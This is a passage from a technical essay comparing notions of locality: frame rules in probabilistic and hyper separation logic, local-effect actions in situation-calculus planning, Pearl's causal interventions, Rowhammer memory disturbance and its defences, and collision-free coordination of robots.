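Jereb and Simpson (2025), in *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule*, keep only the ban on modifying variables in the frame. They make the other two conditions unnecessary by including safety in the meaning of a triple. A command faults if it reads a variable that has no value, and a triple is false if its precondition allows such a fault.

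They illustrate the need for safety with a command that replaces X by its remainder after division by 2:

> {true} X := X mod 2 {X = 0 or X = 1}

If we ignore faults, this triple is true. Let the frame be the assertion that Y is 0 or 1, and suppose that X and Y both start at 0 with probability 1/2 and both start at 1 with probability 1/2. The precondition "true" mentions no variables, so it is independent of the frame, and we can apply the frame rule to conclude that X and Y are independent afterwards. But the command has changed nothing, so X and Y are still always equal.

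Under Jereb and Simpson's definition, the original triple is false because "true" also allows states in which X has no value. A correct precondition must mention X, and the frame rule then requires X to be independent of Y from the start. Fault avoidance rules out {true} [x] := 1 {true} for heaps in much the same way.

This safety requirement implies a property called relative tightness, which means that the final values of the variables in the postcondition depend on the initial state only through the variables in the precondition. The frame rule follows from this property, even for programs with unbounded loops, which the earlier logic excluded.

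Independence is harder to preserve when someone outside the program makes choices. A program might flip a fair coin x and then let an adversary set y to 0 or 1. An adversary who can see x can always make y equal to it, so x cannot safely be in the frame while the adversary chooses. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who cannot see the coin and must fix every choice in advance, in a list that the program reads in order. In this program, y is then independent of x, and the frame rule gives the right answer.

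It can still fail if the program's path depends on the coin. Suppose the program flips a coin to set x, requests y from the adversary only if x is 0, and then always requests z. Suppose also that the adversary's list begins with 1, 0. If x is 1, the program skips y and uses the first entry for z, so z is 1. If x is 0, it uses the first entry for y and the second for z, so z is 0. In both cases z equals x, although the adversary never saw the coin.

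The command that sets z does not mention x, but it uses the program's current position in the list, and that position depends on x. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the position as part of the state. Their frame rule allows a random variable in the frame only if it is "private", meaning independent of the position.

### Several runs at once

Gospodinov and colleagues' Hyper Separation Logic has a frame rule for claims that compare several runs of a program. Each assertion describes a set of states rather than a single state. To apply the rule, one splits each state in the set into two parts with separate heaps, so that the set of first parts satisfies one assertion and the set of second parts satisfies the other.

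The frame can therefore describe a relation between runs. In one of their examples, a program calls a function that uses a secret value but does not use the cell y. The program later adds the contents of y to its public output, so proving that the output does not reveal the secret requires knowing that y contains the same value in every run. The frame rule preserves this fact across the function call. If the frame stated only that y exists, the fact would be lost.

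The rule has the usual condition that the command must not modify variables in the frame. It also has three other conditions, one of which restricts placeholders whose values can differ before and after the command. Let δ be a placeholder for the contents of the cell at x. The assertion x ↦ δ is true both before and after [x] := 42, because δ can change from 5 to 42. If δ = 5 were allowed as a frame, one could wrongly conclude that the cell still contains 5.

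The frame must also describe only states in which no error has occurred. In this logic, a command does not run from an error state, so a frame that added an error to the initial state would stop the command from doing anything. For example, x := 5 normally changes x from 0 to 5, but with such a frame x would stay at 0.

Finally, the frame must not assert that a state of some kind exists. Suppose the frame is the claim that at least one state in the set has 7 in the cell at address 11. If the command loops forever from every initial state, there are no final states, so the claim becomes false even though the command never touched that cell. Gospodinov and colleagues believe they could drop this condition for programs that always finish.

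## Planning robots: actions that change only the objects they name

Researchers who study robot planning treat an action as local if it changes facts only about the objects it names. After such an action, the robot can update its knowledge with little computation. Moving a single block is local in this sense, but driving a loaded truck is not, because it also moves the cargo, which the action doesn't name.

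### Situations and successor state axioms

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. John McCarthy and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s, and most planning researchers who use it now follow a version by Raymond Reiter. In this language, S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A fluent is a property that can change between situations.

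Ponomaryov and Soutchanski (2017), in *Progression of Decomposed Local-Effect Action Theories*, illustrate the language with the blocks world, where a robot stacks blocks into towers. On(x, y) means that block x is directly on block y, and Clear(x) means that no block is on x. The action move(x, y, z) takes x off y and puts it on z. It is possible only if x is on y, x and z are both clear, and x and z are different blocks.

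Reiter's answer to the frame problem was to write one successor state axiom for each fluent, covering every action that can make it true or false. The axiom for On is:

> On(x, z, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃y (a = move(x, y, z)) ∨ (On(x, z, s) ∧ ¬∃y (a = move(x, z, y)))

In words, x is on z after an action if the action moved x from some block onto z, or if x was already on z and the action did not move it elsewhere. Painting a block does not appear in the axiom, so it leaves On unchanged. A domain with a thousand fluents needs only a thousand of these axioms, however many actions it has. But the designer must know every action that affects each fluent. If the designer overlooks one, the axiom wrongly implies that the action leaves the fluent unchanged.

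### Local-effect actions

*On First-Order Definability and Computability of Progression for Local-Effect Actions and Beyond* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2009) calls an action local-effect if every fact it changes is about objects named in the action. For example, move(A, B, C), which moves block A from block B to block C, makes On(A, B) and Clear(C) false, and makes On(A, C) and Clear(B) true. These facts involve only A, B and C, so any other blocks stay as they were.

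If the robot knows whether every fact is true, it can keep a list of the true ones, cross out the two that the action makes false and add the two that it makes true. Usually it knows less, and its knowledge base, the set of sentences it takes to be true, might include "C is on D or on E" or "every clear block is at an even height". When an action changes one of the facts such a sentence covers, the robot can't keep the sentence as it stands, but deleting it would lose information about the other facts.

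The solution is an operation called forgetting. To forget a fact, the robot writes out its knowledge base twice, once with the fact replaced by "true" and once with it replaced by "false", and joins the two versions with "or". Liu and Lakemeyer give the example of a robot that believes every block is clear and has to forget whether A and B are. There are four versions, one for each combination of truth values, and joined with "or" they simplify to "every block other than A and B is clear". The robot then adds what it knows about the new situation.

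With c changed facts there are 2^c versions. In *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, Claßen and Liu (2026) prove that the size of the updated knowledge base is at most a constant times 2^c(n + m), where n is the size of the old knowledge base and m is the size of the successor state axioms.

They also show that c is at most l × b^a, where l is the number of fluents that the action affects locally, b is the number of objects it names, and a is the largest number of objects in any one fact. In the blocks world, l is 2, b is 3 and a is 2, so the limit is 2 × 3² = 18, but the actual number is 4. The limit is loose because it treats Clear as if it took two objects and counts both impossible facts like On(A, A) and facts that this move never changes, like On(B, C). The difference matters in an exponent, since 2^18 is 262,144 and 2^4 is 16. But neither number depends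 on how many blocks there are, so the updated knowledge base grows only in proportion to the old one.

The robot can often discard most of the versions. Liu and Lakemeyer give the example of a move in a blocks world with a third fluent, which records whether a block's height is even. The move can change five facts, which gives 32 combinations, but the robot knows four of the five, so only two combinations remain. The number of combinations left therefore depends on how much the robot doesn't know about the facts it is changing.

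In the worst case, the factors multiply from one action to the next, so ten moves that each change four facts could make the knowledge base up to 2^40, or about a trillion, times its original size. Actions without local effects can be worse still. Fangzhen Lin and Reiter showed in 1997 that updating a knowledge base may require second-order logic, which can generalise over properties as well as objects and has no complete proof system.

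### Changing and depending

To compare this with the frame rule, we can treat each fact as a memory cell that contains "true" or "false". A small state is then a record of some of the facts, and two records can be joined if they share no facts and together describe a possible arrangement of blocks. The footprint of move(A, B, C) consists of the four facts it changes and Clear(A), which it depends on but does not change. The move is a local action in the frame rule's sense because, given those five facts, it has the same result whatever other facts we add, and it leaves the added facts unchanged.

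This works only because the description includes Clear. If the designer recorded only On, the robot would have to check On(D, C), On(E, C) and so on for every block to establish that nothing is on C, and each new block would enlarge the footprint. Clear(C) records in a single fact that none of these blocks is on C. Recording empty places made the Petri net's transition local in the same way.

Not every local-effect action is local in this sense, because the planners' definition restricts what an action changes but not what it depends on. Suppose press(x) lights lamp x if no other lamp is lit. The action changes only a fact about x, so it is local-effect. If lamp 1 is the only lamp, press(1) lights it, but if we add a second lamp that is already lit, press(1) does nothing. The second lamp is unaffected, but what we learned about lamp 1 in the smaller world is no longer true. The press action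 therefore violates the frame property in the same way as the allocator that always returned the lowest free address.

An action can also connect separate parts of a robot's knowledge. Ponomaryov and Soutchanski study knowledge bases that divide into parts with little vocabulary in common, such as one part about blocks and another about items in stacks. In their example the division survives every update, so the robot has to work it out only once. But they warn that a single action can destroy such a division, even in a simple domain. Suppose a robot sets a lamp to show whether block A is on block B, without knowing whether it is. The action changes only the lamp, but the robot then has to remember that the lamp is lit exactly if A is on B, which connects its knowledge of the lamp to its knowledge of the blocks. The command X := Y made two random variables dependent in much the same way.

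Whether an action is local-effect also depends on how many objects the designer makes it name. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, considers an action pickup(x) that takes block x from the table. If we drop the requirement that x is on the table, the robot can also use pickup(A) to take A off B. The action then changes On(A, B) and Clear(B) without naming B. The action unstack(A, B) has the same effects but is local-effect because it names B.

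### Trucks, briefcases and boxes

Ponomaryov and Soutchanski's example of an action without local effects is drive(t, l₁, l₂), which moves truck t from l₁ to l₂. It also changes the location of every parcel in the truck. If the truck is carrying three parcels, the action changes eight facts about location, two for the truck and two for each parcel. Only the truck's two facts are entirely about objects named in the action.

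The designer could make the action name every parcel, which Ponomaryov and Soutchanski call awkward. The action would need a separate version for each possible number of parcels, and c would grow with that number. With ten parcels, 22 facts would change, and 2^22 is about 4.2 million.

Liu and Lakemeyer instead define a broader class, the normal actions. An action is normal if its effects depend only on fluents that it affects locally or not at all. Driving a truck is normal because it moves the parcels in the truck but does not change which parcels are in it. Their own example is moving a briefcase and its contents.

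*First-Order Progression beyond Local-Effect and Normal Actions*, by Liu and Claßen, describes an action that is not normal. A robot drops a box from a shelf, and everything in the box breaks and is no longer on the shelf. Whether the contents break depends on whether the box was on the shelf, but the action also changes what is on the shelf, including contents it doesn't name. The action is not normal because one of its non-local effects depends on a fluent that it also affects non-locally.

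Their acyclic actions allow such chains of dependence as long as they never form a loop. In this example, what breaks depends on what is on the shelf, which depends on what is in the box, and the chain ends there. An acyclic action cannot increase a counter by one, because the counter's new value depends on its old value. The frame rule can handle this, because a command that adds one to the number in a cell depends only on that cell, which is in its footprint, so the command is local.

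The broader classes have their costs:

| Class | Example | Limit on the size of the updated knowledge base | Can the robot always repeat the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-effect | Moving a block | O(2^c(n + m)) | Yes |
| Normal | Driving a loaded truck | O(2^c(n + m)²) | No |
| Acyclic | Dropping a full box | O(2^(c+d)(n + m)) | No |

Here c counts only the facts the action affects locally, and d is the length of the longest chain of dependence, which is 2 for the dropped box.

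For local-effect actions, the knowledge base can contain any first-order sentences. For normal actions, a fluent with non-local effects may appear only in sentences that state either a condition for it or a consequence of it, such as "if a parcel is marked urgent, it is at the depot" and "if a parcel is at the depot, it has a label". Claßen and Liu's method forgets the parcels' old locations by combining every condition with every consequence, so ten of each can produce a hundred new sentences, which explains the square in the table.

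For acyclic actions, no sentence may link two fluents that the action affects non-locally. A robot about to drop the box, for example, could not have "nothing broken is on the shelf" in its knowledge base. This restriction lets the method merge all the sentences about each fluent into one, which removes the square from the limit. Claßen and Liu note that normal actions would also have the smaller limit if their knowledge bases obeyed the restriction.

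The last column shows a more serious problem for a robot that has to keep working. Liu and Claßen show in *On Action Theories with Iterable First-Order Progression* how the method can fail after one step. In their example, an explosion breaks every unshielded object, and the robot can shield an object by covering it. The robot knows that no shielded object is broken. It then covers A without knowing whether A is already broken. Afterwards it knows that either no shielded object is broken, or no shielded object other than A is broken. This sentence lacks the form that the method for normal actions requires, so the robot cannot use the method again to work out the effects of an explosion.

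They fix this with a class of domains whose knowledge bases may contain such either-or sentences. In exchange, non-local effects may depend only on fluents that every action in the domain affects locally, whereas the original definition considered one action at a time.

### Indirect effects and Dennett's robot

A designer can state once that a parcel in a truck is wherever the truck is, which is simpler than listing the parcel's movement as an effect of driving, towing and every other action that moves a truck. Driving then changes the truck's location directly and the parcel's location indirectly. Deriving the indirect effects of actions from general rules like this is known as the ramification problem.

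An ordinary "if-then" sentence is not enough to infer that a parcel moves with its truck. Suppose the truck has driven to the depot. The sentence "if the parcel is in the truck, it is where the truck is" is true whether the parcel came along or fell out and stayed behind. Lin therefore makes the rule causal, so that being in a truck at the depot causes the parcel to be at the depot.

Lin also found a missing indirect effect in a standard collection of planning problems. In one problem, a monkey walks between locations and can carry bananas, but the description of walking included only the change in the monkey's location, so a banana that started at location 1 could never get to location 2. Lin's program derived the missing effects from a rule that what the monkey holds is wherever the monkey is. The program took eight seconds to process the 27 actions in this problem and spent about 90 per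 cent of that time on effects that depend on the circumstances. It took half a second for a blocks world with 18 actions and no such effects.

The best-known story about a missed indirect effect comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb that will soon go off. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb explodes.

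The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. Its bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They then teach a third robot to distinguish relevant from irrelevant consequences. It stands outside the room identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, and its bomb also explodes before it can act.

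A rule that things on a wagon move with it would have saved the first robot. Pulling the wagon is a normal action, like driving the truck. Successor state axioms would have spared the second robot a separate proof that the walls keep their colour. But both remedies require the designer to know in advance which connections matter. The third robot has to find this out for itself, which is closer to the problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for AI in general.

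Sometimes a different description makes an indirect effect disappear. Lin treats aliasing in C programs as a case of the ramification problem. If a program changes a value through one pointer, the changes seen through other pointers to the same cell count as indirect effects. In separation logic, only that cell has changed, and the other pointers still hold the same address. Similarly, we could record only that a parcel is in the truck and look up the truck's location when we need the parcel's. Driving the truck would then change no facts about the parcel.

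But this would not have saved Dennett's first robot. "The bomb is on the wagon" was true both before and after the robot pulled the wagon, so that fact could have been in the frame. The robot needed to know whether the bomb would be near the battery, which depends on where the wagon is. So a frame can be preserved without containing the facts the robot needs.

### Pearl's local interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a different kind of locality in his book *Causality* (2000). In his models, each variable has its own equation, which represents the mechanism that sets its value. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Pearl's example is a row of dominoes. Tipping the first one makes the whole row fall, but the action is local in Pearl's sense because it disturbs only the mechanism that was keeping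 the first domino upright.

Take a truck with a parcel on board, and suppose that a customer receives a message when the parcel reaches the depot. A small model has three equations:

- The truck's location is whatever the schedule specifies.
- The parcel's location is the truck's location.
- The customer has a message if the parcel has reached the depot.

Suppose someone sends the truck to the depot against the schedule. This replaces the first equation with "the truck's location is the depot". The other two equations stay the same, but the parcel's location and the message change because of them. The schedule does not change, because an intervention affects only variables that depend, directly or indirectly, on the one it sets. Lin's rule about parcels and trucks has the same advantage as these equations, since the designer writes it once and it applies whatever moved the truck.

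Pearl's locality therefore preserves mechanisms, while the frame rule preserves the state itself. Even if an action is local in Pearl's sense, we have to check that no chain of equations leads from the truck to the parcel before we can conclude that the parcel stays where it is. To apply the frame rule, we need to know only that the added cells are separate from those the command needs, not how the rest of memory works.

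On a heap, the two kinds of locality coincide. Each cell's mechanism is to keep its value until a command writes to it, and no cell's value depends on another's. A write overrides this mechanism for one cell and changes only that cell. In the truck example, the parcel's location depends on the truck's, so changing one mechanism changes several values.

Pearl's locality is also an assumption about the world, and an action can violate it. If the driver brakes so hard that the parcel falls out, the parcel's location no longer follows the truck's. The action has changed the mechanisms for both the truck and the parcel, so a model that replaces only the truck's equation will predict the wrong location for the parcel.

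## Rowhammer: memory cells that change without being accessed

The proof that memory commands are local assumes that a cell keeps its value until a command writes to it. Dense memory chips do not always behave this way. If a program makes the chip open one row of cells often enough, bits in nearby rows can flip even though no command has accessed them. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer.

### Why nearby rows lose their data

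Most computers use DRAM as their main memory. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells sit in rows, and a wire called a wordline runs along each row. To reach any cell, the chip raises the voltage on its wordline, which connects the whole row to a buffer. This drains the cells, and the buffer immediately writes their charge back. The chip then reads from and writes to the buffer until it lowers the voltage and closes the row.

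Charge also leaks away by itself, so the memory controller refreshes each row by opening it, which restores the charge. In DDR3, the standard for memory in the early 2010s, this happens every 64 milliseconds, and every cell is supposed to hold its data for at least that long.

Kim, Daly and colleagues found in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that repeatedly raising and lowering the voltage on one wordline makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge much faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. They suggested three possible causes: electromagnetic coupling between wordlines, unintended conductive bridges, and energetic electrons that stray into the neighbouring row.

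Their study covered 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers. They opened and closed each row about every 55 nanoseconds for a full refresh interval of 64 milliseconds, then searched the module for changed bits. They found errors in 110 modules, or 85 per cent, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Most of the unaffected modules were among the oldest, from before the manufacturers moved to newer production processes. Of the three modules they examined closely, the most sensitive showed errors after only 139,000 activations of a row, about an eighth of the number that fit into a refresh interval. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

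The errors appeared only in rows other than the one being opened, because opening a row also refreshes it. Kim and colleagues concluded that the chips violated two basic requirements: a read should change nothing, and a write should change only the data at the address written. Different programs can have data in neighbouring rows, so a program that accesses only its own memory can corrupt another's. The program can therefore change cells that it neither accesses nor has permission to write.

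### What fails, and what does not

Let C be a program that reads the cell at address 10 a million times. The triple {10 ↦ 5} C {10 ↦ 5} is true, and the frame rule gives

> {10 ↦ 5 * 11 ↦ 7} C {10 ↦ 5 * 11 ↦ 7}.

Suppose a machine stores these two cells in adjacent rows, and each read opens the row again. The number 7 is 111 in binary, so if the first bit flips, the cell at address 11 will contain 3.

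Rowhammer is consistent with the soundness theorem, which is about commands in the model, where the derived triple is true. The claim that the chip's reads behave like the model's reads is false, but it was never part of the proof.

On the machine, C violates the frame property but not safety monotonicity. It finishes without a fault and receives no signal that the frame has changed.

A single read changes no bits in the neighbouring rows, but a few hundred thousand reads may. This is also consistent with the fact that a sequence of local commands is local, because the chip's full state includes how much charge each cell holds, not just its bit. Each time a row opens, its neighbours lose a little charge, and the losses add up until the next refresh. If we describe the state by its charge, even one read violates the frame property, though the loss is too small to flip a bit.

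One could try to repair the model by enlarging the state, as with the memory allocator's free set, to record each cell's remaining charge. A read's footprint would then include the neighbouring rows, and only rows further away could be in the frame. But the prover would have to know which rows are neighbours, which depends on how the manufacturer maps addresses to physical rows. Kim and colleagues had to argue for manufacturers to disclose this mapping. Whether a cell flips also depends on the data in nearby cells.

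The physics is not settled either. In *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*, Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025) found that measurements on real chips disagreed with simulations of the underlying devices. They suspect that either the methods for working out a chip's internal layout are unreliable or the simulations omit a major cause of errors. *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model for Understanding, Evaluating, and Mitigating DRAM Read* (2026) proposes a better model because earlier ones did not account for access patterns, timing and data together.

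The 2014 account of what triggers the errors was incomplete. In those tests, opening a row once and reading it many times caused no errors, so repeated opening seemed essential. *RowPress* (2023) found that keeping a row open for longer also disturbs its neighbours. A model that counted only how often each row opened would have missed this effect.

### Newer memory and graphics processors

The problem has worsened as cells have shrunk. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) puts the number of activations needed to flip a bit at around 10,000 in the most advanced chips, compared with 139,000 in the 2014 study.

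DDR5, the current standard for main memory, has error correction built into the chips (on-die ECC). In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zürich and Google demonstrated Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack on DDR5. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that it worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer. The researchers said they had proved that "on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer" (The Hacker News, 2025). Their evidence is narrower than that claim suggests, because they tested modules from only one manufacturer on one AMD platform, as Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* points out.

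Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer errors on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction turned off, but none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

They then tested how such flips affect five neural networks that classify images. A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and these networks stored each weight in 16 bits. For each of four flips, the researchers made 50 attempts per network, hitting a different weight each time, and recorded the worst result. Averaged over the five networks:

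| Bit flipped in one weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest bit of the exponent | 71.26% | 0.08% or 0.09% |
| A bit of the fraction | 71.26% | 71.24% |

The exponent sets the scale of the number. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, while changing the lowest bit of the fraction turns it into about 0.5005. So the damage depends far more on which bit flips than on how many do. A ruined network keeps running and returning answers, so someone has to check its accuracy to notice the damage.

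A year later, three of the same researchers and a colleague showed that many more bits could be flipped than the count of eight had suggested. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a more intense access pattern on four NVIDIA models and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte with error correction off. On the A6000, the better test raised the figure to about 114,000, from 16 in the 2025 study of the same model. An error rate measured under one pattern of use therefore sets no upper limit on the rate under another, which matters for any defence that is only meant to keep errors rare.

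### Refreshing more often

The most direct defence is to refresh the cells before they lose too much charge. Kim and colleagues found that a short enough refresh interval eliminated the errors. The most sensitive modules they tested needed a refresh about every 8 milliseconds instead of every 64. This would raise the share of the memory's time spent on refreshing from 1.4–4.5 per cent to 11–35 per cent. After the study appeared, almost all system vendors increased the refresh rate on machines already in use because, according to Mutlu, they had no other practical remedy.

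It is cheaper to refresh only the rows at risk. Kim and colleagues proposed a method called PARA, in which the controller makes a random choice every time it closes a row. With a small probability p, it refreshes one of the two neighbouring rows, picked at random. A given neighbour therefore has a probability of p/2 of being refreshed each time. If an error needs N activations, the probability that the neighbour gets no refresh during all of them is

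> (1 − p/2)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this probability is about 2 in 10²². Even if someone kept up the worst access pattern for a year, the chance of an error would be about 1 in 10 trillion. In simulations with p = 0.005, the extra refreshes slowed programs by only 0.2 per cent on average.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless state that PARA "cannot prevent disturbance errors with absolute certainty", because it may by chance never refresh the threatened row. The probability of failure also depends on N. If N falls to 10,000, as in newer chips, the same p gives a failure probability of about 0.7 per cent in each refresh interval, and the worst access pattern would cause an error after about ten seconds on average. Raising p to 0.01 makes the probability negligible again but requires ten times as many extra refreshes. Someone therefore has to know N and adjust p when N changes.

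Manufacturers chose a related method for DDR4, the standard after DDR3. DDR4 chips are designed to identify heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours, and vendors claimed this made the chips free of Rowhammer. Mutlu reports that a 2020 study refuted the claim, and later work found the protection easy to bypass in every chip tested.

N is also hard to establish. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*, tested 212 DDR4 chips and measured the threshold of each sampled row 1,000 times. A single row's threshold varied unpredictably between measurements. Manufacturers don't publish these thresholds, and thorough testing of one chip can take months. A defence based on the lowest threshold measured so far may therefore let some errors through.

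### Correcting the errors that remain

Error-correcting codes deal with flips after they happen, using extra check bits stored with each block of data. In the usual scheme, the hardware can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three or more may go unnoticed. If only one bit has flipped, a program that reads the block gets the right value, so the frame appears unchanged even though the physical cell changed.

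In the 2014 study's worst module, about 9.7 million 64-bit blocks had a single error. This kind of code would have corrected those blocks, which made up about 98 per cent of the blocks affected. Another 181,856 blocks had two errors, and 2,266 had three or four.

Detecting an error without being able to correct it causes a different failure. When Lin and colleagues repeated their 2026 tests on the A6000 with error correction on, they caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Such an error makes the card stop all running programs and leaves it unusable until someone resets it. One user's memory accesses can therefore stop another user's program, even if that program would have run safely by itself. In terms of the frame rule, error correction has replaced a silent change to the frame with something like a fault. However, some errors still corrupted data without stopping the card in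 time, and the researchers showed that an ordinary user could still gain full control of the machine.

Combining defences can make errors much rarer. Olgun and colleagues modelled memory whose refresh defence relied on a single measurement of each row's threshold. With error correction as the only backup, their worst case was one uncorrectable error every 14,200 hours, or about 19 months. Adding a check of every row about every 65 hours and a large safety margin for any row that had shown an error raised this to 18.4 million hours, or roughly 2,100 years. A cloud company running 100,000 such modules under the same conditions could still expect an uncorrectable error about every eight days.

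Proofs in separation logic are still useful on such a machine, but their conclusions are weaker. If the chance of an uncorrected flip during a run is at most ε, what the proof establishes about the model holds on the machine with probability at least 1 − ε. Over a thousand runs, the chance that this conclusion fails at least once could be as high as 1,000ε. ε has to come from measurements of the hardware and cover hostile programs as well as ordinary ones.

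### Locality as an engineering product

According to Kim and colleagues, manufacturers have known since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, that memory cells can disturb each other. They responded by improving the insulation between cells and testing chips before sale. The chips in the 2014 study had passed those tests.

Software alone cannot make memory rows independent. An operating system controls which addresses a program may use, but *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) points out that this does not isolate programs if rows in the chip can disturb each other. Hardware and software can work together to keep different users' data physically apart. Lin and colleagues note that some NVIDIA cards can divide their memory so that users never share a bank, the block of rows within which one row can disturb another. This prevents the attack on other users' data that Lin and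 colleagues demonstrated in 2025. A user's own rows can still disturb each other, so the division protects only the part of the frame that belongs to other users.

Engineers have to keep updating these protections as cells shrink and researchers find new access patterns, and the protections slow computers down. On the A6000, error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. In October 2026, Antipov reported in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that AMD had slowed DDR5 memory to guard against an attack that had not yet caused any known incidents.

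## Robots sharing a workspace: footprints in space and time

Two robots collide if they try to occupy the same place at the same time, much as two programs interfere if they use the same memory cell. Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey (2020), in *Multiparty Motion Coordination*, used this similarity to prove that robots working together will not collide. In their system, each movement reserves a region of space that can change from moment to moment, and a separating conjunction states that the regions of two groups of robots never overlap.

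### A cart and two arms

Their main example is a cart that shuttles between two fixed robot arms, one red and one green. In each round the cart chooses an arm. If it chooses the green one, the round goes as follows:

1. The cart sends the message "arrive" to the green arm and "free" to the red arm.
2. The cart drives to the green arm, which carries on with its own work in the meantime.
3. The cart sends "ready" and stands still while the green arm picks an object from it.
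4. The green arm sends "ok" and goes back to its own work while the cart drives away.

The red arm does its own work throughout steps 2 to 4. The programmer writes all this as a choreography, a single script for the whole group, and the system works out from it what each robot has to do. In outline, the script after the first messages is

> (steps 2 to 4, for the cart and the green arm) * (the red arm works).

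Because of the separating conjunction, the red arm needs no further messages until the round ends. Without it, the red arm would have to switch movements at the same time as the cart and the green arm, so they would have to notify it at each switch.

### What a movement reserves

A motion primitive is a basic movement such as driving to a position, standing still or picking up an object. Its specification has a precondition and a postcondition, like a Hoare triple. But robots can affect each other in the middle of a movement, so Majumdar and colleagues add several other items:

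- an assumption about what other components do during the movement
- a guarantee about the robot's own motion
- a footprint, which is the region the robot may occupy at each moment
- the range of times at which the robot is ready to communicate
- whether a message may interrupt the movement.

For example, the cart starts at rest, accelerates at a constant rate until halfway and then brakes at the same rate. At 1 m/s², it takes four seconds to cover 4 metres. Its simplest footprint is a box that moves with it.

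The simplest footprint for an arm is a half-sphere around its base. The cart has to enter the half-sphere to make a delivery, so the two footprints would overlap and the proof would fail. Letting the footprints change over time solves this. The "arrive" message gives the arm the cart's position, its destination and the least time it could take to get there. The cart then stays behind a line that advances towards the arm at a steady speed. The arm stays above a height that rises as the cart approaches, except directly over its base, and the cart stops short of the base. The cart and the arm can therefore use the same space at different times.

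Each robot's motion also has to fit the region it has reserved. Suppose the line covers the 4 metres in four seconds. After three seconds it has advanced 3 metres, but the cart, which is already braking, has covered 3.5, so the cart would leave its region even though it arrives on time. To stay ahead of the cart, the line has to cover the distance in about 3.4 seconds or less.

The system uses an assume-guarantee rule to prove that two movements are safe together. The rule requires that each robot's guarantee provides what the other assumes, and that the two footprints never overlap under both guarantees. At most one of the movements may be uninterruptible, and the other robot must be ready to receive a message when that movement ends. Each robot relies on the other's guarantee, so the proof avoids circularity by working forward in time. If both robots have kept their guarantees so far, neither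 can be the first to break one.

### Separate groups

The separating conjunction has stricter conditions. No message may pass between the two groups, and no movement in one group may depend on physical variables of the other. Each group must also have a region that contains all its footprints, and the two regions must not overlap at any moment. An arm mounted on a cart has to be in the cart's group, because the arm's weight and position affect how the cart moves.

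Here * joins activities, so its use is closer to separation logic's concurrency rule than to the frame rule. While the cart visits the green arm, the red arm keeps moving just as it would if the cart and green arm were absent, whereas a frame would stay unchanged.

As with the Petri net, driving is a local action only if the small state records the empty space the cart needs. Otherwise, someone could add a crate in the cart's path. Reserving the whole path prevents this.

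Majumdar and colleagues prove that if the choreography and the robots' programs pass all the checks, and no robots overlap at the start, then the robots never collide and never get stuck waiting for a message. As with memory, the theorem is about the model.

### Verification times

Majumdar and colleagues compared the system with their own 2019 version, which had no separating conjunction. In the first test, carts drove back and forth in parallel lanes. The 2019 version checked all the carts together and soon reached the 200-second limit with more carts. With the separating conjunction, the time grew only in proportion to the number of carts.

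They also tried four tasks from earlier work. Nearly all the verification time went on checking that the movements were compatible:

| Task | 2019 system, without * | 2020 system, with * | Lines of choreography, 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm on a cart fetches an object | Over 3,600 s | 7 s | 22 and 42 |
| Two carts meet, and the arm on one takes an object from the other | 2,224 s | 70 s | 14 and 26 |
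| Two carts and an arm all move at once | 599 s | 203 s | 15 and 17 |
| A cart passes under an obstacle between exchanges with an arm | 187 s | 114 s | 21 and 65 |

We cannot attribute all of the improvement to the separating conjunction, because the 2020 system also replaced fixed time steps with continuous time. The first row also overstates the difference. The 2019 system's automated solver failed on two of the 217 questions for this task, possibly because of a bug in the solver, and settled the rest in 134 seconds. The third task improved much less than the first two, presumably because there is less to separate when all the robots move around each other.

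The researchers also found that bugs in the earlier verifier had made it skip some collision checks. Fixing the bugs made the 2019 system slower than originally reported.

The largest test added a producer that puts red or green objects on the cart and a sensor that identifies their colour. Checking the movements took 2,410 seconds, or about 40 minutes. The researchers did not try this task with the 2019 system, so they have no measured comparison for it.

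They then ran the task on real robots, with people doing the jobs of the producer and the sensor. The cart estimated its position from its own movements alone, so its errors accumulated, and the researchers reset its position by hand in every round. These resets were needed to maintain the proof's assumption that the cart is where its program takes it to be.

### The workspace as a heap

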